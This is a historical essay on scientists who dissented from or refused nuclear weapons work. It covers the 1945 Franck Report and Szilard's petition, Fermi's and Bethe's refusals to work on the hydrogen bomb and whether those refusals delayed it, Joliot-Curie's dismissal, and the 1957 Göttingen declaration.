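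The Franck Report called for an international agreement on nuclear weapons, with real inspection. An international board could ration uranium ore, or let countries mine freely and account for every pound. The seven signatories believed that all the great powers would want such an agreement and that only mistrust stood in the way, so how the world first learned of the bomb mattered a great deal. They argued that other countries would find it hard to trust a nation that had built the bomb in secret, dropped it without warning and then proposed to abolish it. They suggested demonstrating it in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations, then the alliance against the Axis. America could then offer to renounce the weapon if other countries would help supervise it.

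The report argues mostly from prudence. Kirstein (2001), in *Manhattan Project Scientists and the Use of the Atomic Bomb*, calls the case for a demonstration tactical, not ethical, and stresses that the report left room for bombing Japan afterwards. The seven signatories would have accepted such bombing if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum. They also offered a non-pacifist argument to readers who thought international control was hopeless. If an arms race was coming anyway, America should delay it by not showing the bomb to anyone, and spend the next five or six years building a large stockpile.

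Kirstein makes the signatories sound a little colder than they were. They called the bomb an indiscriminate means of destroying civilian life, and pointed out that America had large stocks of poison gas it did not use. Gest, in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, cites the historian Alice Kimball Smith as writing that they personally found the moral argument convincing. Army censors later blacked out one sentence of the report. In an update to *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, the historian Wellerstein (2012) deciphered it as a fear that other nations would come to see the United States as "a nascent Germany", though he isn't certain of the word "nascent". Franck and Szilard had both left Germany because of Hitler. The signatories seem to have kept such thoughts short because they expected officials to respond better to reasons of national interest.

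The seven signatories were badly wrong about one technical matter, the power of the first bombs. They doubted it would be enough to break Japan's will, and expected a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT to take about ten years. The Trinity test produced an explosion of roughly that size five weeks after the report.

### The panel's answer

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June to give it to Stimson. One of Stimson's aides falsely told him that the Secretary was away, so he handed it to an assistant. Compton attached a covering note complaining that the seven had not mentioned the lives the bomb would probably save, or the danger that, unless it was used in this war, the world would have no adequate warning about the next. Byers points out that this was false. The seven had discussed saving American lives and argued that the loss of trust might outweigh it, and they had proposed the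 demonstration as a way of revealing the bomb to the world.

Compton also assured Stimson that the Scientific Panel would consider the report within a few days. As one of the panel's four members, he then helped judge a document he had already criticised. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, dated 16 June, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) replied that they could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" and saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use.

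Von Hippel and Yoshida (2016) observe in *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power* that the panel changed the demonstration's intended audience. The seven signatories wanted to show the bomb to America's allies to make a postwar agreement possible, but the panel asked whether a demonstration would make Japan surrender. The panel's four physicists put the war with Japan first, though they understood the original purpose, since they mentioned their colleagues' wish to outlaw atomic weapons. They also recommended telling Britain, Russia, France and China about the bomb beforehand and inviting their suggestions.

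On that narrower question they had a reasonable case. Von Hippel and Yoshida conclude that few officials would have seen a night explosion over Tokyo Bay. The fireball would have faded to a tenth of its peak brightness in about eight seconds and left no lasting evidence of what the bomb could do. They think an explosion over the wooded mountains near Tokyo would have been a better demonstration, because it would have knocked down and burned the trees across three kilometres. It might have influenced Japan's leaders as much as the destruction of two distant cities, but they don't claim to know.

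Both groups of scientists said they had no special authority in politics. The Franck Report's seven signatories thought their knowledge obliged them to speak anyway. The panel made its disclaimer in the same document that endorsed military use of the bomb.

The Interim Committee met again on 21 June and confirmed its earlier view. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history on the Atomic Archive website, the committee reduced the panel's advice about the allies to a suggestion that Truman mention a new kind of weapon at the Potsdam conference.

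### Who read it?

The report reached Stimson's office, but Stimson may not have read it. According to Kirstein, Stimson's assistant George Harrison told him about it in a memorandum on 26 June, five days after the committee met. Harrison described the report as opposing the use of the bomb against any enemy country at that time, and left out the conditions under which the seven would have accepted its use.

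The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says it is uncertain whether Stimson ever saw the report. Krepon (2011) writes that Stimson and his advisers found its recommendations unpersuasive. Both could be right, since Stimson could have rejected the idea based on Harrison's summary alone. Vaynman (2005), in *Nuclear Time Capsule*, says that it is unclear how much the Truman administration discussed the report, and that neither the panel nor the committee seriously considered its proposals for international control. Rabinowitch remembered feeling that "a kind of soundproof wall" surrounded the Chicago scientists, who could write to Washington or go there and talk to somebody but never got a reaction.

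A more attentive reader probably would not have changed the outcome. Kutchesfahani (2020), in *Prominent nuclear scientists did not recommend the atomic bombings of Japan*, suggests that the government might have avoided the bombings if it had followed the report. But Truman later told his adviser Clark Clifford that he had considered a demonstration and decided it would not be enough after so much carnage. Ralph Bard, the Under Secretary of the Navy, had better access than any of the seven signatories. He sat on the Interim Committee and dissented from its advice to bomb without warning. According to Gest, he left his post on 1 July, then met Truman and told him that the naval blockade had made a full invasion unnecessary. Truman replied that he had considered the invasion carefully, and the plans went ahead.

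### Szilard's petition

Szilard had been trying to reach a president since the spring. Einstein wrote to Roosevelt on his behalf, but Roosevelt died on 12 April with the letter unopened on his desk. Szilard then saw Byrnes, who thought having the bomb would make the Russians more manageable. After the report failed too, Szilard drafted a petition to Truman and asked his colleagues to take a moral stand. In *Szilard petition, cover letter* (Szilard, 1945), sent with the first draft, he reminded them that many people condemned Germans for not protesting against the Nazis.

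The petition is milder than that letter. The final version of *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), dated 17 July, asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless America had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. Even then, it asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) describes the original draft as a plea to avoid using the bomb at all costs. But Kirstein quotes that draft, which already allowed the United States to reconsider if Japan rejected the terms.

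Seventy people in Chicago, including Szilard, signed the final version of the petition. Of the other six who had signed the Franck Report, only Nickson joined him. At the project's site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, 67 people signed a text that asked for a demonstration, and eighteen signed another. Gest, who had signed at Oak Ridge as a young chemist, later searched the National Archives file and put the total at about 152. The counts vary slightly because the Chicago names were spread across nine copies. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded the physicist Edward Teller not to circulate the petition.

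The signatories were a minority of the project's staff, but a poll in Chicago suggests that many more people had doubts. Fifteen per cent wanted to use the bomb in whatever way was militarily most effective. Another 46 per cent chose a "military demonstration in Japan", followed by a new chance to surrender before full use. The wording of this option allowed people to count its supporters in two ways. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy, added the two figures and concluded that 61 per cent favoured using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. In 1960 *U.S. News and World Report* included the same 46 per cent in the 72 per cent who had wanted a demonstration, in Japan or America, before any use in combat.

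Szilard's colleagues pressed him to send the petition through official channels, and on 19 July he gave it to Compton. Compton passed it to Nichols, who passed it to Groves, and it reached Stimson's office on 1 August. Harrison put it in the secret file. Gest notes that Stimson had returned from Europe on 30 July, though he also repeats the usual explanation that Stimson was still away. A War Department memorandum of 1946 gives the more candid reason that the proper authorities had already settled the question. Szilard later wrote a story in which the Russians try him as a war criminal. He offers the petition in his defence, but the prosecutor has it struck out because Szilard should have known better than to send it through Groves.

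The petition was riskier than the report. On 4 July, while Szilard was still circulating the first draft, Groves wrote to Churchill's science adviser for material to use against Szilard, but found nothing he could use (*Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard*, 1945). Officials later drew up lists that sorted the Chicago signatories into "important" and "not important" and recorded when many of them left the project. Gene Dannen, in his notes to the petition, treats the lists as probable tools of retaliation, but Kirstein found no evidence of a purge. The museum says that few signatories continued in weapons work after the war. Many could not get security clearance, and others did not want to make weapons.

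### Publication and reputation

In January 1946 Rabinowitch asked the army to declassify the Franck Report. According to Wellerstein, the request was part of a campaign by the Atomic Scientists of Chicago for the McMahon bill, which would put atomic energy under civilian control, and against the May–Johnson bill, which favoured the military. The officer who forwarded his request guessed that the scientists wanted to show they had recognised the political problems before the bombs fell.

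The army agreed to release the report but required eight changes. Some concerned thorium, from which reactors can make bomb material, and others were purely political. The censors cut a sentence saying that surprise use of the bomb might destroy all chance of international agreement, but left the same point in the summary. They also cut the closing plea to treat the bomb as a matter of long-range national policy.

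The report appeared on 1 May 1946 in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which had grown out of the Franck group. The museum dates the magazine's founding to September 1945 and Kutchesfahani to December, perhaps because the organisation existed before the first issue. The 1946 Atomic Energy Act created a civilian commission, but the report deserves little credit for that, since the seven signatories had written about international control and said very little about who should run atomic energy at home.

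Rabinowitch edited the *Bulletin* until his death in 1973 and helped start Pugwash. His son Alex, commenting on Kutchesfahani's article, remembered that the news of Hiroshima was the only thing he ever saw his father cry over. Szilard gave up physics and became a professor of biophysics at Chicago, where he studied how bacteria grow and mutate. He kept campaigning for the control of nuclear weapons and received the Atoms for Peace Award in 1959.

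The Chicago scientists got their first public hearing because they had built the bomb. In October 1945 Rabinowitch and the physicist John Simpson, who had signed Szilard's petition, published an article in *Life* called "The Atomic Scientists Speak Up". By then almost everyone who had worked on the bomb was calling for international control, but the Franck Report's seven signatories could prove that they had done so before Hiroshima. On 17 August Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) gave Stimson their views on postwar planning in *Letter from the Scientific Panel of the Interim Committee*. In a passage quoted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the four men, who had rejected a demonstration two months earlier, wrote that the country's safety could depend only on making future wars impossible.

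The Franck Report's seven signatories owe their fame to their forecast as well as their dissent. The people who signed Szilard's petition had also worked on the bomb and objected to its use, on plainer moral grounds, but few people remember them for it. Their petition stayed secret until 1958 and contained no detailed forecast that readers could check. The Franck Report was in print three years before the first Soviet test. In it, the seven had written that other countries might need three or four years to overcome America's head start, and the Soviet Union needed four. Vaynman also credits them with seeing that controlling nuclear materials was the key to stopping the spread of the weapons.

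Other parts of the forecast were less impressive. The seven were certain that Americans, once they understood the bomb, would support every attempt to make its use impossible. No one can test the prediction their advice depended on, that a surprise attack would ruin the chance of international control. The arms race they feared did follow, but von Hippel and Yoshida suspect that Stalin's paranoia might have produced one anyway. They also doubt that sparing Hiroshima would have created as strong a taboo against nuclear weapons as destroying it did.

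Most of the credit for the report has gone to Franck, whose name is on it, and to Szilard and Rabinowitch, who kept campaigning. Of the other signatories, Seaborg is better known for his chemistry, which won him a Nobel Prize, and most readers would not recognise the names of Hughes, Nickson or Stearns.

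## Did refusing to work on the hydrogen bomb slow it down?

Refusals probably delayed the hydrogen bomb by a few months at most. Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe, the most eminent physicists who declined to work on it in 1949, were both helping with the calculations before the end of 1950, and nobody had a workable design until March 1951. But their case is a better test of what refusing can do than Meitner's or Rasetti's. Few people were as well qualified for the job, and Bethe had run the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war. Their colleagues knew their views, and Edward Teller, who was recruiting for the project, complained widely in Washington about the opposition.

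### The committee's advice

Teller and Fermi discussed a hydrogen bomb over lunch in early 1942. According to *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), no scientist at Los Alamos raised a moral objection to the idea during the war. A fission bomb was to heat the fuel, deuterium, which is a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium is cheap, and more of it would make a bigger explosion, so the bomb's power had no obvious upper limit. People usually spoke of a bomb a thousand times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

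The Soviet atomic test of August 1949 turned the hydrogen bomb from a slow research effort into an urgent political question. Teller, Ernest Lawrence and Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, wanted a crash programme. The commission consulted its nine-member General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired. Eight members met in Washington from 28 to 30 October. The ninth, Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe. He had signed the Franck Report four years earlier, but now he wrote to Oppenheimer that although he deplored the prospect of such an effort, he could not conclude that the country shouldn't make it.

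All eight members at the meeting advised against a crash programme. They said that only exploding a complete bomb would test the design, and that it might do no more damage per dollar than fission bombs. They also thought the country could hardly use it without exterminating civilians. They put the chance of success within five years at better than even, so technical doubt was not their main reason. The same report recommended more fission bombs of more kinds, including tactical ones, which shows that they did not oppose nuclear weapons as such.

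One of them, Lee DuBridge, the president of the California Institute of Technology, later worked out the costs in a letter. The area an explosion destroys grows as the two-thirds power of its energy, so a thousand times the energy destroys only a hundred times the area. He thought thirty ordinary atomic bombs could do the same damage to any realistic target. The fissionable material and reactor time for one hydrogen bomb would make about eight atomic bombs. After allowing for other costs, he estimated that the hydrogen bomb was only two or three times cheaper per square mile destroyed.

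Six members, including Oppenheimer, DuBridge and Harvard's president, James Conant, wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally. They warned that it might become "a weapon of genocide". They argued that American atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate with even if the Soviet Union built a hydrogen bomb, and that by holding back, the United States could help limit total war by example.

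Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote a separate opinion in harsher language than the majority's, but their recommendation was milder. They called the bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and said that even the knowledge of how to build it was a danger to humanity. They wanted America to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop the weapon. They thought this would be safe without inspectors, because nobody could perfect such a bomb without a test, which other countries would probably detect. By making renunciation conditional, they implied that America would have to build the bomb if the Soviet Union did.

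Several members had changed their minds only recently. Nine days before the committee finished its report, Oppenheimer had written to Conant that it would be folly to oppose exploring the weapon. On the Saturday of the meeting, Fermi still thought one had to explore it, and Rabi said the government would go ahead anyway and the only question was who would be willing to join in. Galison and Bernstein give Conant much of the credit for the result, because he had declared that the bomb would be built "over my dead body". They also fault the report for never explaining why the Soviet test was a reason to stop work that the committee had supported, at a slow pace, since 1947.

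### Truman's decision and the twelve physicists

The commission split three to two against the bomb, but nearly everyone else with influence over Truman wanted it. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, saw no moral difference between one huge explosion and many smaller ones that did the same damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff said it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon. Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State, listened to Oppenheimer and afterwards asked how anyone could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. On 31 January 1950, Acheson and the Secretary of Defense recommended going ahead, and David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, reluctantly joined them. Truman approved the recommendation in a seven-minute meeting and announced his decision the same day. Galison and Bernstein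 think the decision was virtually inevitable.

Truman also forbade officials and advisers to discuss the hydrogen bomb in public. When Lilienthal gave the advisory committee the news that afternoon, he found the meeting "like a funeral party". Some members asked whether they should resign. He urged them to stay, and they did.

Physicists outside government could still speak, and on 3 February twelve of them issued a statement at the end of an American Physical Society meeting in New York. They included Bethe and his friend Victor Weisskopf, who had also been at Los Alamos. The statement called the hydrogen bomb "a means of extermination of whole populations" and asked the United States to promise never to use it first. It did not call on other physicists to refuse to work on the bomb. The timing was bad, because the Atomic Energy Commission announced the same day that Klaus Fuchs had been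 a spy.

Bethe defended the proposal at length in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in April. Bethe (1950) argued in *1950: The Hydrogen Bomb* that America's quarrel with the Soviet Union was mainly about means. He thought most people could accept the professed Soviet aim of a decent living for everyone, but not the labour camps and the spying. If America killed millions of Russians to teach them the value of the individual, he argued, it would give up its own case. He also thought the weapon would leave America worse off, because America had many more large cities to lose, often within reach of submarines. But he conceded one valid reason for building the bomb, deterring the Russians from using theirs. Someone who accepted that reason could oppose the bomb in peacetime and still end up working on it.

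### Fermi's refusal

The story of Fermi's refusal comes from Teller, who told it in *Should the hydrogen bomb be built?*, an interview recorded in 1996. He recalled that in the autumn of 1949 he got permission to recruit for Los Alamos and went to Fermi first. Fermi, who had just returned from a trip abroad, said he hoped the bomb would not work and that everybody, including the Soviets, would be happier if it didn't. He said Teller could try it, but "I will not work on it".

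Teller was recalling a conversation from nearly fifty years earlier, but he had little reason to invent a rebuff from a friend whose opinion he valued so highly. Still, his account fits a little oddly with the documents from the time. On 29 October Fermi told the advisory committee that somebody had to explore the bomb. On 9 November Teller wrote to the mathematician John von Neumann that Fermi seemed "at least temporarily convinced" by the committee, which does not read as if Fermi had already flatly refused him. Perhaps Fermi thought the country should explore the bomb but did not want to take part himself.

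If so, Fermi changed his mind within a year. In 1950 he went to Los Alamos and worked with the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam on whether deuterium would keep burning once ignited. They found that the reaction would probably die out. When Teller told the advisory committee that autumn that better data might rescue the design, Fermi answered that better data would probably confirm their finding.

We can only guess why Fermi went back. He had supported the hydrogen bomb during the war, opposed it in late 1945, supported it again from 1947 and opposed it in October 1949, so another change was not out of character. The opinion he wrote with Rabi also left him room to return, since it allowed for building the bomb if the Soviet Union would not agree to stop. His calculations badly damaged Teller's plan, but they do not prove that he was quietly continuing his opposition, because finding that a design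 cannot work saves its builders a lot of wasted effort.

### Bethe's refusal and return

Bethe, who later campaigned for arms control, wavered before he refused. Teller remembered that Bethe first said yes. Bethe wrote in 1954 that he had the greatest misgivings from the start. Both may be right, because Oppenheimer told Conant on 21 October 1949 that Bethe was seriously thinking of returning to Los Alamos full time.

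Bethe said he decided against working on the hydrogen bomb after a long conversation with Weisskopf. They tried to picture the world after a war fought with such bombs and agreed that, even if America won, it would not be the world they wanted to preserve. Bethe apparently had a similar talk with another physicist, George Placzek.

On 14 February 1950 Bethe put his refusal in writing to Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos. He called developing the weapon "morally wrong and unwise for our national security" and said he would take no part in discussions about it, though he might decide differently if war broke out. When he visited Los Alamos around the start of April and defended the advisory committee, almost everyone was hostile.

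War broke out in Korea at the end of June, and Bethe began working on the hydrogen bomb that summer. In 1954 he told the government's security board that his main motive had been the hope of proving the bomb impossible (*Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*). In a secret essay that year, which Los Alamos published after its declassification, he wrote that such a proof would have applied to the Russians too and would have made both countries safer than any weapon could (Bethe, 1982, *Observations on the Development of the H-Bomb*).

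This argument has some merit. If Bethe refused to work on the bomb, only the American project lost his help, whereas a law of nature that made the bomb impossible would have stopped everybody. The hope was realistic in the summer of 1950, because Ulam's results were getting worse for Teller every month. But it is far easier to show that one design fails than that every possible design does. Bethe also may have had a motive for giving this explanation in 1954. He had publicly condemned the bomb and then helped to build it, and he was testifying for a friend accused of obstructing it. Galison and Bernstein mention his hope but attribute his return to the Korean War and fear of the Soviet Union. Their account agrees with the exception he had made in his letter to Bradbury, months before he could have needed an excuse.

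When a workable design appeared in the spring of 1951, Bethe lost his hope, but he did not leave again. He now thought that if the bomb was possible, America should have it first. He was back at Los Alamos in early 1952, while the theorists worked on major problems in the design of the first full-scale device. At the hearing, he said he might have felt differently in 1949 if the new design had existed then. His 1954 essay includes testimony that the advisory committee, too, "would never have opposed the development" in that case. This makes it hard to treat the opposition of 1949 as purely moral, because at least some of the opponents found it easier to condemn the bomb while they doubted that it would work.

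### Teller's recruiting

Teller toured American universities in early 1950, looking for theoretical physicists. *Fission before Fusion and the Rarity of Atoms*, a chapter of Anne Fitzpatrick's history of the programme, describes his shock at the coldness of his younger colleagues. Some raised moral objections, but many simply didn't want to deal with secrecy, loyalty checks, the FBI and politicians.

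Bradbury had no more luck recruiting physicists. In March he reported that Julian Schwinger of Harvard would not come as things stood and that Richard Feynman was "pretty definitely 'no'". He blamed public ignorance and the lack of enthusiasm among influential physicists like Oppenheimer, Bethe and Weisskopf. A year later the physicist John Wheeler, who had taught Feynman before the war, tried to recruit him for a group he was starting at Princeton to work on the bomb. Wheeler put the chance of war by September at 40 per cent or more and told Feynman that he would make more difference there than anywhere else in the country, but Feynman turned him down.

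Not all of these were conscientious refusals. Feynman already planned to spend the year in Brazil, and universities did not like to release their best people. John Manley, the associate director of Los Alamos, thought that many good scientists found weapons of mass destruction morally repugnant but would come if they believed the country's defence required it. Wheeler himself had been reluctant. He was in Europe when the commission asked him to join, and he put off the decision until Niels Bohr asked him over breakfast whether he imagined Europe would be free of Soviet control without the bomb.

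Labour was a critical problem for the hydrogen bomb, as Fitzpatrick says, but the shortage began well before the refusals. The theoretical division at Los Alamos had 35 senior members in 1945 and eight in 1946. Most of those who left had gone home to teach and do research. By 1948 there were 14, and Bradbury hesitated to hire more because the town had nowhere to house them.

While Teller was complaining about recruitment in 1950, the division grew from 22 scientists to 35, according to Bradbury's figures, which Bethe cites. Teller and Wheeler reported that summer that the number of theoretical physicists had fallen. They may have been right, since many of the new staff were not due until the summer. Teller's real objection was to the quality of the recruits. Most were fresh from their doctorates, and he thought that a dozen good men could be worth as much as the rest of the 400 people the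 laboratory meant to hire. Bradbury agreed that the laboratory could use one or two physicists like Bethe, but said they were too rare to hire by the dozen.

### What held the bomb up

Teller and Wheeler told the advisory committee in 1950 that a shortage of "the right men" had made theoretical analysis a major bottleneck. Other shortages would have stopped them even with a full staff. The calculations for Teller's design were so complicated that no existing machine could do them in a reasonable time. Los Alamos had planned the calculations by September 1948 and finished the mathematical preparation by the end of 1949, but Bethe says that adequate computers did not arrive until mid-1952.

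Tritium was even more of a problem. This heavier form of hydrogen ignites more easily than deuterium, so Teller meant to use some of it to start the reaction. But it had to be made in reactors that could otherwise make plutonium for fission bombs. Early in 1950 Ulam and his colleague Cornelius Everett checked the old estimates by hand and found that the design would need an enormous amount of tritium. In November Gordon Dean, the new chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told Congress that the country might have to give up 100 or 150 fission bombs to get a single hydrogen bomb.

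The most serious obstacle was that the design was wrong. After Ulam and Fermi had shown that the deuterium would probably stop burning, Teller proposed a series of complicated remedies, none of which looked promising. Early in 1951, Ulam brought him a new idea, which Teller combined with his own work. They would use the fission bomb to compress the fuel as well as heat it. They issued a secret report on 9 March, and within a month Teller had a complete design on paper, in which radiation from the fission bomb compressed the fuel. Fitzpatrick writes that the new design needed no tritium. It solved the worst technical problems at once. Los Alamos tested the first full-scale device, called Mike, on 1 November 1952, less than twenty months after the report.

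Bethe testified at the hearing that there had been no delay, because between January 1950 and early 1951 there was no sound technical programme for extra people to work on. He compared the discovery of 1951 to a stroke of genius that nobody could have planned.

Bethe had an interest in saying this, since it cleared Oppenheimer and himself of having delayed the bomb. The claim is also too simple, because Bethe himself believed that despair over the old design drove Teller to the new one. If Bethe and Fermi had gone to Los Alamos in November 1949, they might have discovered that the old design was hopeless some months before Ulam did, and Teller might have despaired earlier. Bethe allowed that somebody could have thought of the new design sooner, but he argued that it would then have taken longer to turn into a weapon, because the laboratory was smaller, the computers were slower and Los Alamos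 didn't yet have a fission bomb good enough to set off a hydrogen bomb.

Fermi and Bethe refused for less than a year, so their refusals probably didn't delay the bomb any longer than that. A delay of a few months seems more likely, and it is quite possible that there was none. The time Teller lost by recruiting instead of calculating for much of 1950 should count too, but he would have spent it on a design that didn't work.

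### Suspicion

The people who wanted the bomb were much surer than Bethe that opposition was slowing it down, and some of them complained to the FBI. When the government learned about Fuchs, Strauss told FBI director J. Edgar Hoover that the case would make other physicists "very careful of what they say publicly". Strauss also planned to show Bethe parts of Fuchs's confession, which he thought would straighten Bethe out and have a good effect on the other physicists. According to Galison and Bernstein, the case did not change Bethe's position.

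Conant ran for president of the National Academy of Sciences in the spring of 1950 and lost. Wendell Latimer, a Berkeley chemist who supported the hydrogen bomb, later told the FBI that he had helped defeat him because Oppenheimer "had Conant in his hip pocket". In April 1952 another Berkeley chemist, Kenneth Pitzer, told the FBI that Oppenheimer had been "instrumental in persuading other outstanding scientists not to work on this project" and might be disloyal. Latimer warned Truman about Oppenheimer's "mystic pacifist philosophy", although Oppenheimer had been pressing for tactical atomic bombs. Teller told the FBI that he did not think Oppenheimer disloyal but hoped the government would remove him from the committee. He asked the bureau to keep some of his other statements quiet because his position would be untenable if his colleagues heard of them. Truman let Oppenheimer's term expire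 that summer, along with those of Conant and DuBridge.

The charge that Oppenheimer had discouraged others from joining came up again in 1954, at the Atomic Energy Commission's hearing on his security clearance. Bethe testified that Oppenheimer would never discuss policy with him after Truman's decision and, as far as Bethe could remember, gave no opinion on the statement by the twelve physicists. But Galison and Bernstein quote a letter that Bethe wrote to Weisskopf on 14 February 1950, the day he sent Bradbury his refusal. In it he reported a long talk with Oppenheimer, who "agreed very much with what we had done and were doing" and wanted them to keep the issue alive.

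Bethe may have forgotten the conversation. The letter suggests that Oppenheimer privately encouraged public criticism of the bomb after Truman had decided to build it, but it does not show that he told anyone to stay away from Los Alamos. In March 1950 Bradbury described him as neutral and wished he would do more. That autumn Oppenheimer gave Wheeler what Wheeler called "fatherly advice" about setting up the Princeton group. His accusers mostly resented his lack of enthusiasm, which they believed was keeping younger physicists away. They may have been right, but the project had no workable design at the time, so it is not clear what it lost by not having those physicists.

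The Atomic Energy Commission withdrew Oppenheimer's clearance. He had advised the government against the hydrogen bomb but had never refused to work on it, and he kept his post as an adviser after losing the argument. Bethe had refused in writing and campaigned in public, yet he was back at Los Alamos within months. Oppenheimer's left-wing past made him an easier target. He also had far more access to the government, and the bomb's supporters seem to have feared an opponent inside it more than one outside it.

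### When a refusal might have worked

Manley's remark about recruiting largely explains why the refusals did not last. Scientists who objected to the bomb mostly accepted that a sufficiently dangerous enemy would justify it, and by the end of 1950 American troops were fighting the Chinese in Korea. Bethe had stated an exception to his refusal in advance, and Fermi and Rabi's opinion contained one too. A refusal with such an exception is honest, but a government can wait until the exception applies.

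Timing also limited the effect of the refusals. While Fermi and Bethe were staying away, the project lacked a good idea, and more people could have done little to help. After March 1951 it had the idea and badly needed skilled theorists to turn it into a device, but by then Bethe was working on it. Those who continued to refuse, such as Feynman, might have sped up the work if they had joined. But Los Alamos managed without them, and even without Teller, who left in the autumn of 1951 because he disliked the organisation, some of the staff and the date of the test. Bethe notes that the test took place on schedule.

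Refusing could have mattered more if most of the leading theorists had stayed away from 1951 onwards, regardless of the Korean War. Wheeler found the shortage of people who could turn ideas into early designs terrifying, and new graduates could not replace them quickly. But the right people would have had to refuse, and nobody could have known in 1949 who they were. Ulam did the calculations that exposed the flaws in the old design, and he supplied part of the new one. He already worked at Los Alamos and had no moral doubts about the work. He thought it a conceit to assume that something can't be done if you won't do it. That was a sensible view for most physicists to take, but he may have been one of the very few whose refusal would have made a difference.

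Even if Ulam had refused to work on the hydrogen bomb, his refusal would have delayed only the American one. The Soviet Union had begun its own programme by 1949 and first tested a thermonuclear weapon in August 1953.

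## What happened when scientists refused in public and together?

Scientists who turned down work on the wartime bomb had to keep quiet about it, and the twelve physicists who publicly criticised the hydrogen bomb did not ask anyone to refuse to build it. From 1950 on, some scientists announced their refusal publicly. Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who ran France's atomic energy commission, did so at a Communist Party congress. Eighteen West German physicists signed a joint declaration in 1957, and thousands of American academics signed a pledge in 1985 and 1986. They got far more attention than Rasetti did, but it is hard to name a weapon that any of them stopped.

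### Joliot-Curie's dismissal

Few people in France could speak about atomic energy more competently than Joliot-Curie. He was one of the first to conceive of the nuclear chain reaction, and he built the country's first reactor after the war, as Sweet writes in *France's Oppenheimer*. During the occupation he worked for the Resistance. The Germans arrested him twice, and an influential German physicist helped him get out both times. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Fred Joliot*, he secretly joined the Communist Party in the spring of 1942, when it was a leading force against the Nazis.

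After the war, Frédéric Joliot-Curie led France's atomic energy commission. He also led the World Peace Council, the World Federation of Scientific Workers and the France-USSR Association (Mairson, 2018). The Nuclear Museum reports that he insisted France would never develop nuclear weapons. In early 1950 he launched the Stockholm Appeal, a worldwide call to ban them. In April he went further, telling the French Communist Party's national congress that progressive and communist scientists would not give "a jot of their science" to make war on the Soviet Union.

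Premier Georges Bidault soon dismissed Joliot-Curie. Bidault said that, whatever Joliot-Curie's qualifications, his public statements and "unreserved acceptance" of the party's resolutions made it impossible to keep him. The American magazine Time welcomed the news, calling his tenure an "absurd and dangerous mockery". Joliot-Curie kept his professorship, as the Atomic Archive's *Frédéric Joliot-Curie* notes, but he lost the atomic programme he had started. A few months later his wife Irène, who had shared the Nobel Prize with him, lost her post as a commissioner.

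Joliot-Curie lost more professionally than Rotblat did for leaving Los Alamos, and nobody could doubt that he meant what he said. But in that speech he refused only to help fight one country, which had tested its own atomic bomb eight months earlier, and did not reject nuclear weapons work in general. His admirers on the left could see this as a scientist refusing to serve a war, but Bidault saw a senior official taking his party's side in a possible war, and it is hard to see how any Western premier could have kept him on. His sacrifice was evidence of loyalty to the party as much as of horror at the bomb, so people who distrusted the party had little reason to listen to him.

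The dismissal also removed him from the one job in which he could have obstructed a French bomb. France tested its first bomb in the Algerian desert in 1960, two years after he died. Even if he had kept quiet and stayed in the job, he might not have prevented it, since a government that wanted a bomb could have replaced him later.

### The Göttingen declaration

In the mid-1950s, American troops in Germany were equipping themselves with tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, and in 1956 West Germans began to argue about whether their new army, the Bundeswehr, should have them too. According to the University of Göttingen's *The "Göttingen Manifesto"*, concern grew when Franz Josef Strauss, the minister for atomic affairs, became defence minister. At first, nuclear physicists who advised the government, among them Otto Hahn and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, tried privately to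 stop the plan to arm the Bundeswehr with these weapons.

In April 1957, within a day of a British defence paper on missiles, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer declared that West Germany must have some atomic weapons too, according to Time's *Atoms, Stay Away*. He also described tactical weapons as a kind of advanced artillery. Lorenz (2011), in *Protest of the physicists*, calls that remark a rhetorical mistake and treats it as the trigger for the physicists' public declaration.

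Eighteen physicists published their reply on 12 April. They began by correcting Adenauer. In the English text on the University of Göttingen's *The Manifesto*, they explain that "tactical" only means that armies will use the weapons against troops as well as civilians, and that each one has an effect similar to the Hiroshima bomb. Then they refused. Bopp, Born and colleagues (1957), in *Göttingen Declaration*, stated that none of them would take part "in any way" in making, testing or using atomic weapons. In the next sentence they promised to go on working for peaceful atomic energy. Max Born signed, and so did Hahn, Fritz Strassmann, Max von Laue and Werner Heisenberg. (One English version lists Wolfgang Pauli by mistake for Wolfgang Paul.)

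It is unclear what the eighteen physicists gave up by refusing. In 1954 West Germany had promised its allies not to make atomic weapons on its territory, and Adenauer wanted American ones, which required no German physicists. He first complained that the eighteen had not come to him, then met five of them in Bonn within the week. The joint statement after the meeting confirmed that West Germany would not produce nuclear weapons and therefore had no reason to ask physicists to help. This was shrewd, because Adenauer could fully accept their refusal and still arm the Bundeswehr with American weapons.

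*The Spectator*'s "Adenauer and the Gottingen Veto" (1957) praised the eighteen scientists for avoiding hysteria and for not extending their protest to nuclear warfare in general. It described their refusal as a "hint" that they would not cooperate with a German bomb project.

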